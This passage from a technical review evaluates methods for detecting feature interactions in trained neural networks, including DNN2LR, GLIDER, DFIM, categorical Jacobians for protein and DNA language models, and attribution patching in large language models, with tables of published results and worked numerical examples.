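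A control matters most on the Employee dataset, because its nine fields form only 246 pairs, triples and quadruples, and DNN2LR tests 45 of them (18%). A random list of that length would include a good share of the useful combinations. A method that chooses pairs by a statistical measure of association, without a network, reached 89.12% on this dataset, 2.37 points above plain logistic regression. DNN2LR's gain was 2.83 points.

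The lists of selected combinations raise a similar doubt. Liu and colleagues list the top 20 for BNP and PPD. On BNP, the field v50 appears in 13 of the 20, alongside 11 different fields. If all 132 fields were equally likely to appear, we would expect each to appear less than once. On PPD, the field UserInfo_16 appears in eight of the 20.

One explanation is that v50 really changes the effect of many other fields. Another is the co-occurrence error described earlier, which pairs a field that often passes the threshold with unrelated ones. A strong main effect alone could cause this error, because DNN2LR differentiates the probability instead of the logit.

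The selection step offers only limited protection because it can accept combinations of fields that do not interact. The risk is smaller in the credit paper, where the regression fits the weights of the original fields first and keeps them fixed while fitting the weights of the candidate cross features. The cross features can then absorb less of the main effects than they could in a joint fit.

The published lists don't show which explanation is right, and because the field names are anonymous, an expert can't judge whether the pairs are plausible. Two tests could help: computing four-point differences of the network's logit for v50 and each partner, and shuffling the partners in the candidate list while keeping the number of times each field occurs. If the regression predicts equally well with the shuffled list, the scores identify useful fields but not which of them interact.

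### GLIDER and advertising data

*Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) introduces GLIDER, which also counts how often interactions recur across samples but scores combinations of fields instead of single fields. It starts from AutoInt, a trained network that predicts clicks on advertisements. For each of 1,000 validation samples, GLIDER makes altered copies with some fields switched off, either by setting a category's embedding to zero or by replacing a number with its average. For each sample, it then trains a small network to reproduce AutoInt's predictions for these copies and applies NID to the small network's weights. Finally, it ranks the combinations by the number of samples in which they appear.

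On the Avazu advertising data, the most frequent interaction was between a device's internet address and the hour, with 525 detections in 1,000 samples. On Criteo, whose fields are anonymous, the most frequent interaction had 691 detections. Compared with a detector that picks combinations at random, a top count above 71 on Avazu or 25 on Criteo is significant at the 5% level. The Avazu interaction is plausible because the hours are in universal time and people in different time zones click at different times of day.

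Interactions detected more often than chance are unlikely to be random picks, but they could still be errors that recur in every sample. The fifth most frequently detected interaction in the Avazu data is between a website's ID and its domain. A site's ID probably determines its domain, so switching off only one of them creates an input that would not appear in AutoInt's training data. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* lists false interactions from such unrealistic inputs as a problem for future work.

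The hour appears in eight of the ten most frequent Avazu interactions, much as v50 dominates the BNP list. NID scores whole combinations, so DNN2LR's co-occurrence error cannot explain why the hour recurs. A field could therefore plausibly interact with many others, although the Avazu result does not show that v50 does.

To test whether the interactions are useful, the GLIDER team added them as cross features to five recommenders, using 40 interactions for Criteo and ten for Avazu. To limit model size, they kept only combinations of values that occurred more than 100 times in a million training samples. The table gives prediction AUC in percent with and without the cross features.

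| Recommender | Criteo, without | Criteo, with | Avazu, without | Avazu, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 80.69 | 80.80 | 77.94 | 77.95 |
| DeepFM | 80.79 | 80.97 | 77.92 | 77.95 |
| Deep&Cross | 80.76 | 80.86 | 77.91 | 77.92 |
| xDeepFM | 80.84 | 80.97 | 77.85 | 77.87 |
| AutoInt | 80.83 | 80.90 | 77.74 | 77.73 |

The gains on Criteo are 0.07 to 0.18 points, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 points between runs. Advertisers consider a gain of 0.1 points worthwhile. On Avazu there is almost no gain, even though the detections are far above chance and easy to explain. All five recommenders contain neural networks, which may already have learned these interactions, so a lack of improvement is only weak evidence against an interaction. The main experiments also don't compare the detected interactions with random cross features. This comparison would have been especially useful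 on Criteo because the added features increased the number of parameters by 5% to 17%.

Advertising data also contain ID fields with millions of values, which a network can memorize. In *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (2018), Guo, Ye and colleagues tracked gradients while training a click-prediction network at Alibaba. The network predicted new data best after 210,000 training steps. As it began to overfit, the average absolute gradient for user IDs rose far above that of the other 33 groups of fields. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network was memorizing details about individual users that did not carry over to new data. They did not compute interpretation inconsistency, but larger gradients can vary more between samples, so an overfitted ID field could easily pass DNN2LR's threshold. Stopping training early should reduce this risk.

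### Additive models built from a network's interactions

*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) replaces the logistic regression with a sum of small neural networks, one for each input and each accepted interaction. Enouen and Liu first train an ordinary network and score its interactions with an extension of ArchDetect, the method based on four-point differences. To avoid testing every combination, they consider a triple only if more than half of its pairs passed the threshold, and apply the same rule to larger groups. They then train the additive model from scratch.

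The table shows mean squared errors on five datasets, where lower is better.

| Data | Single inputs only | Up to pairs | Up to five inputs | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Household energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
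| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.821 | 0.791 |

For bicycle rentals, adding pairs of interacting inputs reduces the error by two thirds. The strongest interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day. On working days, demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while on other days it stays steady through the afternoon. The ordinary network predicts hardly better than the model without interactions, but a network of the same kind was good enough to detect this pair. As with DNN2LR, a network can help detect a useful interaction even if it doesn't model it well.

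Adding detected interactions made predictions of energy use worse. The larger model fit the training data more closely but predicted new data less well. The interactions may still exist in the original network, so the worse predictions do not prove that the detector was wrong. The ordinary network still predicted best on the song and Higgs boson physics datasets, which suggests that interactions among more than five inputs matter there.

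The NODE-GA2M model includes all pairs of inputs without first detecting which ones interact, so it partly serves as a control. It did better than Enouen and Liu's model with selected pairs on bicycle rentals, house prices, songs and the Higgs data, and worse on energy use and wine. But it uses differentiable decision trees instead of small networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting pairs.

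### How well networks learn products

DNN2LR can only find interactions that its network has learned. In click prediction, researchers disagree about how well ordinary networks learn even products of two inputs. *CAN* (2020), from Alibaba, reports that giving each combination of two features its own embedding can beat models that leave the network to learn the interaction, though it needs many more parameters and more data. This result fits the finding that DNN2LR's regression beats its own network.

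Adding a neural network to a model that already multiplies embeddings improves its predictions. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding DNNs in Feature Interaction Models*, tested this with a factorization machine, which models the interaction of two features as the dot product of their embeddings. Running a network alongside it raised the AUC from 78.48% to 79.27% on Avazu and from 80.25% to 81.37% on Criteo.

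The usual explanation is that the network learns more complex interactions, but Wang and colleagues propose another. In a factorization machine, the gradient for one embedding is the sum of the sample's other embeddings, so training pushes all the embeddings towards the same few directions. The network adds gradients in other directions. With the network, a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings use rose from 89 to 167 on Avazu. Even a network without ReLU, which adds only main effects to the logit, spread the embeddings over more dimensions.

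This cannot be the whole explanation. Placing the network on top of the factorization machine instead of beside it raised the AUC on Criteo by 0.25 points but barely changed the measure, from 70 to 73. The experiments show that a network can improve a model for reasons unrelated to new interactions, so better predictions alone don't prove that the network contains interactions to detect.

### Cross features in current models for tabular data

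Many current systems for tabular data are foundation models, which train on many tables in advance and predict for a new table by taking its labelled rows as input. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tested 26 input transformations, including cross features and products, with successive versions of two model families, TabPFN and TabICL. They used 13 datasets with about 750 to 1,540 samples each.

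The gain for each dataset comes from whichever transformation performed best on it. The median gain fell from 1.21 points with the first version of TabPFN to 0.25 with the third, measured in macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that gives every class equal weight. These figures are optimistic because the best transformation was chosen after seeing the test results. With the newest TabPFN, numeric interactions and group averages improved classification in only one of 11 cases.

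*TabPrep* (2026) describes a procedure that adds up to 2,000 arithmetic combinations of inputs and 100 combinations of categories, along with other new features. When Wu and colleagues tested it on a dataset of aerofoil noise, the procedure reduced TabPFN-2.5's error by 9% but increased TabPFN-3's by 1%. Newer models seem to extract more of this information from the original columns. But Wu and colleagues did not test interactions detected in a trained network, and their datasets are far smaller than those of banks and advertisers.

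Features chosen for a particular problem can still help. *TabFM* (2026) pairs a foundation model with Gemini-3.8-Flash, a language model that writes and revises a program to prepare each dataset. This reduced the error on 41 of 51 datasets, by more than 10% on ten of them. The program can also select rows and blend in other models, but the improvements came mainly from new features. For aerofoil noise, these included the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the viscosity of the air. This is an interaction in the sense used here, but the language model could propose it from known physics, without searching a trained network's gradients.

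## Genetic and protein data: comparison with biology

Unlike a bank, biologists can sometimes look up which of their inputs truly interact. Positions that touch in a folded protein tend to evolve together, and laboratories can measure the protein's shape without a neural network. The interactions a network detects can then be compared with the measured contacts. For most diseases the true interactions are unknown, but researchers can simulate them on genetic data that resemble those of real people, with many correlated inputs instead of the three or ten in most formula tests.

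### Changing one letter of DNA

Transcription factors are proteins that turn genes on or off by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Neural networks can predict from a DNA sequence whether a factor will bind to it. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, introduce Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM) to find out which letters such a network combines. They compute an attribution for every letter, change the letter at position s, and compute the attributions again:

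score of letter t for a change at s = attribution of t before the change − attribution of t after it.

If the two letters do not interact, the attribution of t stays the same and the score is zero. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), gradient times input gives x₂ an attribution of 1. Setting x₁ to 0 reduces this to 0, so the score is 1. DFIM changes only one letter, so that letter must be the partner. DNN2LR uses the same kind of attribution but compares it with an average over samples, so it does not identify the partner.

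After one letter is changed, a single backward pass gives the attributions of all letters. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, each with three possible replacements, covering all 499,500 pairs takes 3,001 passes, including one for the unchanged sequence. Greenside and colleagues compute attributions for the logit rather than the probability. They use both gradient times input and DeepLIFT, which is less affected by saturation because it compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference sequence.

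The first test used 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters. A third contained the motif ELF1, a third contained SIX5, and a third contained both. The network had to identify the sequences with both motifs, an AND function, and did so without error. Some sequences also contained two decoy motifs, but only the pair of ELF1 and SIX5 received high scores. A logit that added the effects of the two motifs could also have classified every sequence correctly, so the scores provide information about this network that its accuracy does not. Because the decoys had no effect on the outcome, a harder test would include a motif with a strong main effect and no interaction.

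On real data, the scores for the factors GATA1 and TAL1, which are known to bind together, were highest when their motifs lay within 20 letters of each other. Greenside and colleagues also compared genetic variants that measurably change the binding of one of five factors with variants that do not. The variants that change binding had higher maximum scores for all five factors. This confirms that DFIM responds to variants that affect binding, but a variant that destroys a motif changes both the output and the attributions of the motif's other letters, so the comparison is weaker evidence that DFIM identifies the right pairs.

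### Visible neural networks

People carry zero, one or two copies of a less common variant at each of millions of places in the genome. In DNN2LR's terms, each variant is a field with three features. Geneticists call interactions between variants epistasis.

*Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks* (van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues, 2025) adapted three detection methods to networks whose connections follow known biology. In a visible neural network, a genetic variant feeds only into units that represent the genes it lies in or affects. The gene units feed into the output, or into units for biological pathways if the network has them. This removes most of the weights and gives each unit a biological meaning.

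NID needed little change because it already scores pairs by the weights into a common unit, here a gene. For DFIM, van Hilten and colleagues altered each of the 100 variants with the highest attributions and recorded which other variant's attribution changed most. They also used PathExplain, the software for Integrated Hessians, in the version that averages over many baselines, and restricted it to 100 variants too. They trained each network in two ways, with the number of copies of each variant as a single input and with a separate input for each of the three possible numbers.

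### Pairs with no main effect

The program GAMETES simulates diseases that depend on two variants, neither of which has any effect by itself. The table gives an example, which assumes that a quarter of people have no copies of each variant, half have one and a quarter have two.

| Risk of disease | No copies of B | One copy of B | Two copies of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies of A | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
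| One copy of A | 10% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Two copies of A | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

In this genetic counterpart of XOR, the risk is 10% for a person with exactly one copy of variant A or exactly one copy of variant B, but not both, and zero otherwise. The average risk is 5% among people with zero, one or two copies of A, so studying A alone would reveal no effect. The choice of comparison can also hide the interaction. The four-point difference is 0 between zero and two copies of each variant, but −20 percentage points between zero and one copy.

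Van Hilten and colleagues simulated datasets with 3,000 or 12,000 people and 25, 100 or 1,000 variants, in which genetics explained between 5% and 30% of the variation in disease. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. With only one true pair, this area is roughly 1 if the pair ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks second, so it is sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking, unlike detection AUC.

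| Method | Networks with prediction AUC above 0.5 | Networks with prediction AUC of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DFIM | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| PathExplain | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NID | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The first column covers 142 of 280 simulations. A network that has learned nothing has an even chance of scoring slightly above 0.5, so many of these 142 probably contained no interaction to find. In the second column, which is a better measure of the detectors, all three usually recover a pair without main effects once the network has learned it. DFIM's lead over PathExplain is small, and van Hilten and colleagues name PathExplain as the best method for GAMETES in their discussion.

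Learning the pair is the harder part. When the two variants belonged to different genes, the networks predicted poorly. These networks combine units for different genes only at the output, by adding their contributions, so they can barely represent a pure interaction between genes. MB-MDR, a conventional statistical method that tests every pair for association with the disease, beat the network-based methods in most GAMETES simulations.

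The second simulator, EpiGEN, starts from artificial genomes in which neighbouring variants are correlated, as they are in real people. Van Hilten and colleagues ran 384 simulations with it, 288 of them with main effects. The interactions were joint-dominant, joint-recessive, multiplicative or exponential. A joint-dominant interaction raises the risk for people with at least one copy of each variant, and a joint-recessive one raises it only for people with two copies of each.

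Every method did poorly on joint-recessive pairs, and even the best, MB-MDR, reached only 0.39. A likely reason is that few people meet the joint-recessive condition. If each variant makes up 30% of the copies in the population and the two are independent, only 0.8% of people meet it, or about 24 in a sample of 3,000, compared with 26% for the joint-dominant condition. MB-MDR failed on multiplicative pairs, which the networks learned best.

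NID did best among the network-based methods in most EpiGEN simulations, although boosted decision trees did better overall. At the same prediction AUC, detection was generally worse than with GAMETES, because a network can predict the disease from main effects without learning the interaction. The AUC threshold of 0.6 that worked well for pure pairs therefore doesn't guarantee detection on real data, where main effects are common.

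### Inflammatory bowel disease

Van Hilten and colleagues then trained visible networks on 32,622 people with inflammatory bowel disease and 33,658 without it, using about 38,800 variants. The prediction AUC on test data was 0.79 with one input per variant and 0.76 with three.

NID's top-ranked pair was two variants in NOD2, a gene with a well-established role in Crohn's disease. Most of the other variants near the top were also known to affect the disease. This gives some confidence in the networks, but these variants are known mainly for their separate effects, so their high ranking does not confirm that they interact.

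Two of the lists look suspicious. In the networks with three inputs per variant, one NOD2 variant appears in all of PathExplain's top 100 pairs, and a variant near the gene IKZF3 appears in 99 of DFIM's top 100. The field v50 dominated DNN2LR's list for insurance claims in a similar way. If the scores describe the probability and not the logit, the final sigmoid could produce this pattern by making the variant with the strongest main effect interact with all the others. The architecture is another reason for doubt, since a single variant is unlikely to share gene units with 99 partners.

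To check the candidates, van Hilten and colleagues took the top 100 pairs from each of seven rankings, six from the networks and one from boosted trees. For each pair, they fitted a logistic regression with a product term to the 35% of people whose data had not been used to fit the networks' weights. Seven pairs remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Narrowing the list first makes such a test practical, because testing all 754 million possible pairs would require a p-value below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Only two of the seven pairs had p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the less strict threshold usually applied to single variants.

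These seven are the best-supported interactions in the study, but they come from the same collection of patients as the training data, so an error throughout the collection would affect both. Another problem is correlation between neighbouring variants, which *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) also says makes such methods hard to assess. Two variants in one gene can both be correlated with a third that nobody measured, and their product may then predict the disease only because it stands in for the third. Testing a separate group of patients would address the first problem, and laboratory experiments could address both.

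Better prediction alone does not establish epistasis either. Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, found that a sparse network predicted the same disease better than additive models and took this as evidence of epistasis. Van Hilten and colleagues consider that evidence unconvincing.

### The categorical Jacobian

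Proteins allow a more direct comparison. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 types, that folds so that some positions far apart in the chain touch. If a mutation changes one of two touching positions, a matching change in the other can preserve the fold. Over millions of years, this leaves a statistical link between the amino acids at the two positions.

Protein language models learn from sequences alone, by predicting amino acids that the training procedure has hidden. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, wanted to know whether one of them, ESM-2, had learned these links. They put each of the 20 amino acids in turn at each position i and recorded how the logits for all 20 amino acids changed at every other position j. They call the full set of changes the categorical Jacobian. In symbols,

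J(i, a, j, b) = logit of b at position j with a placed at i − the same logit for the original sequence.

Each pair of positions then has 20 × 20 = 400 numbers. After subtracting averages and making the table symmetric in i and j, Zhang and colleagues reduce them to one score:

S(i, j) = √(sum of J(i, a, j, b)² over all a and b).

Some positions score highly with everything, for example because the model is generally sensitive to them. The average product correction subtracts the score one would expect from the two positions' general levels:

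corrected score = S(i, j) − (average score of i × average score of j) ÷ average score of all pairs.

Suppose the average over all pairs is 2, and one position has an average of 6 while two others have averages of 2. The expected score between the first position and either of the others is 6 × 2 ÷ 2 = 6, so a raw score of 6 is corrected to 0. The expected score between the other two is 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 2, so a raw score of 5 is corrected to 3 and now ranks higher.

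The same correction could be tried on the lists dominated by v50 or a single genetic variant. It suits proteins because each position can touch only a few others. But a field in a loan application might interact with many other fields, and the correction would then hide true interactions.

The Jacobian measures an interaction in the probability of the whole sequence, although it looks like a first-order effect because only one position changes at a time. The difference between the logits of b and c at position j is the logarithm of how many times more probable the sequence is with b there than with c. Changing position i and subtracting the old difference from the new one gives a four-point difference of the sequence's log-probability. This is exact for a model whose predictions all follow from one joint distribution, and approximate for a language model. Computing the four-point differences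 directly would require changing two positions at a time, which Zhang and colleagues rule out because it takes too much computation.

The scores were compared with the measured structures of 1,431 proteins. For a protein of L positions, the comparison used the L/2 highest-scoring pairs among those more than 24 positions apart. On average, 80% of these pairs were physical contacts, compared with 67% for a standard statistical method that compares related proteins and 87% for a predictor trained on known contacts. ESM-2 had never been trained on structures, so its gradient-free scores recovered the contacts from what it had learned about sequences.

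### Finite changes instead of derivatives

A program represents an amino acid as 20 numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Zhang and colleagues also tried altering these numbers slightly and measuring the response, as a derivative does. Small changes barely affected ESM-2's output. Larger changes gave more accurate contact predictions, and replacing the amino acid entirely gave the most accurate ones. In a linear model, the size of the change would not affect the accuracy.

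Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, found the same for DNA. They replaced one letter and recorded the largest change in the log-odds of any letter at another position. In 172 yeast genes for transfer RNA, a molecule with a well-known fold, this identified the paired letters almost perfectly. Using gradients or hiding the letter worked less well than replacing it.

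A likely reason is that points between two letters or amino acids never occur in training, so the network's slope there doesn't have to match the effect of a real substitution. The slope may be close to zero, as in a saturated XOR network. DNN2LR may have the same problem because its embeddings are also separate points, but neither study tested it. Replacing "teacher" with "nurse" and measuring how the attributions of the other fields change, as DFIM does with letters, would avoid small steps in the field being changed, but it would take one backward pass per replacement. Gradients can still be useful for categories, since Greenside and colleagues obtained similar results with DeepLIFT and with gradient times input when they combined either with a full change of letter.

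How each pair's numbers are reduced to one score also matters. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (Teng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the categorical Jacobian is noisy for RNA, whose four letters give only 16 numbers per pair. Its method, REDIAL, measures changes in the model's internal embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers per position, and then applies the average product correction. But Tomaz da Silva and colleagues predicted RNA contacts from output probabilities with a detection AUC above 0.9 for most RNA families, so the noise may depend on the model or on how one combines the numbers.

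They also used their maps to look for folds in stretches of *E. coli* RNA with no known structure, and found four that chemical experiments in living cells then supported. This is stronger evidence than agreement with known structures, because none of these folds were known when the model was trained.

The same study found that results depend heavily on the network. Models trained only on human DNA learned almost nothing about the structure of human transfer RNA, whereas models trained on many species did learn about it, including some trained without any human DNA. Another family of models predicts letters in blocks of six, and its maps show strong links within each block that have no biological meaning.

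### What accurate contact maps leave open

Many of the proteins that Zhang and colleagues used, or close relatives of them, were probably in ESM-2's training data. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, repeated the test with a smaller version of ESM-2. The Jacobian's precision was 73% on 200 proteins from the original benchmark but only 37% on 29 newer proteins without close relatives in a large sequence database. Some of the drop may be because the newer proteins are harder.

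On the newer proteins, a simpler method predicted contacts more precisely than the Jacobian. It uses attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how strongly each position draws on every other. Averaging the ten heads that best matched the contacts of ten other proteins gave a precision of 46%. The network therefore held information about contacts that the Jacobian did not fully recover, although choosing the heads required a few known structures. The simpler method also takes one pass through the network, whereas the Jacobian takes 5,701 for a protein of 300 positions.

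Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether the models compute contacts from the statistical links between positions. They renamed the amino acids consistently, for example by writing every A as W and every W as K. This preserves all the links, and a conventional statistical model returned the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original top contacts on average over nine proteins. When they swapped only chemically similar amino acids, ESM-2 kept 66%.

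The renamed sequences are unlike anything ESM-2 has seen, so some loss of contacts was inevitable. Batra and Keluskar argue that unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation, because the contacts kept disappearing as they renamed more amino acids, even after the sequences had stopped becoming less probable to the model. They conclude that ESM-2 relies on the identities of particular amino acids. A list of interactions can therefore match measured biology even if the network does not arrive at them in the way the match suggests. The contacts ESM-2 finds on natural proteins can still be correct, and the Jacobian can still describe the network accurately.

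## Text, images and large language models: removing or changing inputs

Researchers don't know which words or pixels truly interact in a film review or a photograph, and they can't measure this in a laboratory as they can the contacts in a protein. They can instead experiment on the network by removing a word, painting over part of an image or overwriting the output of a hidden unit, then comparing the change in the prediction with the change that a score implies. To test an interaction between two inputs, they need a four-point difference, which combines the predictions with both inputs present, with each removed alone and with both removed. Many published tests use shortcuts, such as removing only the highest-scoring inputs or comparing the scores with human labels, so a good result can have little to do with interactions.

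### Sentiment in film reviews

Janizek and colleagues use the sentence "this movie was not bad" to compare two networks trained to judge film reviews. DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, predicts a positive review with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network trained from scratch predicts a negative one with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians, which adds up second derivatives between a baseline and the sample, gives "not" and "bad" a positive interaction in DistilBERT, although "bad" is negative by itself. In the convolutional network most interactions are negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". The scores offer a plausible reason for the two predictions, but a single example doesn't test it. Removing "not" and "bad" from the sentence, first separately and then together, would have tested their interaction directly.

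Tsang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people rated the sentiment of phrases on a five-point scale. They used several methods to score phrases in BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, and correlated the scores with the ratings. They ran a similar test on ResNet152, an image classifier, using labels that show whether each image segment belongs to the object the network named. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a segment that belongs to the object above one that doesn't. Both columns below use only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

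| Method | What it measures | Correlation with phrase ratings | AUC for image segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | Output change when only this group is present | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients | Contributions of single inputs | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Difference | Output change when only this group is missing | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley Taylor Index | Non-additivity | 0.286 | 0.626 |
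| Integrated Hessians | Non-additivity | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley Interaction Index | Non-additivity | −0.018 | 0.530 |

Tsang and colleagues conclude that people cannot interpret Integrated Hessians scores as attributions, but these scores are meant to measure non-additivity, not sentiment. With a blank sentence as the baseline, ArchAttribute gives the network's sentiment score for the phrase, which should match people's judgments if the classifier is accurate.

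The words "bad" and "awful", an example from Tsang and colleagues, show why the two quantities differ. Suppose the logit for a positive review is 0 for a blank sentence, −2 with either word alone and −3 with both. ArchAttribute gives the pair −3, which matches the words' negative meaning. The four-point difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, which is positive because the second word lowers the logit by less than it would alone. Both numbers are correct. The three methods that measure non-additivity have the three lowest correlations in the table, while Integrated Gradients reaches 0.737 without measuring interactions. A low correlation in this test therefore doesn't show that a method is bad at detecting interactions.

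Tsang and colleagues also checked whether the list of top pairs would change if ArchDetect used more than its two settings for the other inputs (all at sample values, all at the baseline). Adding the baseline setting changed the list a great deal, but adding a third setting, chosen at random, changed it little in both BERT and ResNet152. This supports using only two settings for text and images, although the third setting has a weight of only one third in the average, so it can't change the list as easily as the second.

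### Removing pixels from photographs

H-Sets uses the Hessian to build groups of interacting pixels. Mehrotra and colleagues measured the effect of removing the pixels it ranks highest. They tested four image classifiers on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, using 1,000 correctly classified images. Blacking out pixels can change a prediction by itself, because the classifier has never seen images with such holes. They therefore used a measure called ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding image and records how much accuracy falls. A higher value means the removed pixels mattered more.

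The table compares H-Sets with Integrated Gradients, Archipelago (ArchDetect and ArchAttribute combined) and MoXI, which scores image patches by variants of the Shapley Interaction Index. The last column gives the results when H-Sets starts each group at a random pixel instead of the pixel with the largest Integrated Gradients attribution.

| Images and classifier | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets, random start |
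|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
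| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

H-Sets ranks first in every row, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on the bird photographs is only 0.02 to 0.05. With random starting pixels, it does worse than Integrated Gradients on three of the four bird classifiers. Much of its success on these photographs therefore comes from an attribution method that uses only first derivatives.

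It is less clear how much the Hessian itself contributes. On MobileNetV3 and ImageNet, Mehrotra and colleagues varied the threshold for accepting an interaction from 0.1 to 0.8, and ROAD stayed between 0.37 and 0.41. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that it matters little which pixels pass. Reducing the maximum group size from 2,000 pixels to 250 raised ROAD from 0.37 to 0.42. No experiment in the main text replaces the Hessian with a simpler rule, such as adding the nearest pixels in the same region. That comparison would show what the second derivatives add.

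ROAD also can't distinguish interactions from main effects, so a map of individually important pixels would do well on it too. H-Sets scores a group by the absolute slope of the output when all its pixels change together, and adds the same quantity for random subsets of the group. For the additive function x₁ + x₂, this gives the pair a positive score even though the inputs do not interact.

Mehrotra and colleagues also measured how concentrated each map's scores are, using the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have the same score and approaches 1 if a few have all of it. H-Sets scored between 0.89 and 0.98. MoXI scored higher in two of the eight comparisons, and Archipelago tied with H-Sets in another. Raising the size limit from 250 pixels to 5,000 lowered the index from 0.99 to 0.85, so the limit explains much of the concentration. H-Sets took 25 seconds on average to process a bird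 photograph using VGG16 and the usual five groups.

### Cancelling effects in language models

In each layer of a language model, attention heads copy information from some positions in the text to others, and other hidden units transform it. Activation patching measures what one of these components contributes. For example, a researcher runs the model on "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replaces one component's activation, the numbers it passes on, with its activation from a run where the city is Beijing. If the probability of "Spain" falls sharply, the component mattered for that prediction.

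Every component takes a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a text of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation for the other text − activation for the original text) · gradient.

This is gradient times input with the other text as the baseline, and Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why it overlooks important components. One is that the softmax function, which an attention head uses to turn its scores for each position into weights, saturates. It is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1, so its gradient there is close to zero. To fix this, they recompute the weights with the replaced activation and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less computation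 than two ordinary runs.

The other reason is that a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so a small error in either effect can be a large error relative to their total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 90% too low.

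To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.00. In a network with 36 layers, that one estimate raises the average from 0.01 to about 0.04, which is still too low but may be enough for a researcher to notice the component. Kramár and colleagues call the method with both remedies AtP*.

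Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Among the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. A third had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths. The correction helped less when they averaged over many texts, because the cancellation depends on the particular pair of texts. They worry less about false positives, since patching the highest-ranked components one by one reveals them.

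### Redundant attention

In AtP*, the gradient misjudges the effect of changing one component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, called attention self-repair, in which the true effect is close to zero even though the component helps to produce the answer. Exact activation patching therefore misses the component too.

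Suppose an attention head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0. The output is the weighted sum, 1. Removing only the first position's score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The four-point difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, the same as for OR.

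The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If aⱼ is the score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then

gradient for aⱼ = sⱼ × sum over the other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

The sum is small if every other position with a sizeable weight has the same g, because raising one score then only moves weight between equally useful positions. In the example, g is 1 for the first two positions, so the difference between their g values is zero, and the third position has no weight. Second derivatives don't help, because the mixed derivative for the first two scores, −2s₁s₂s₃, also vanishes as s₃ approaches zero.

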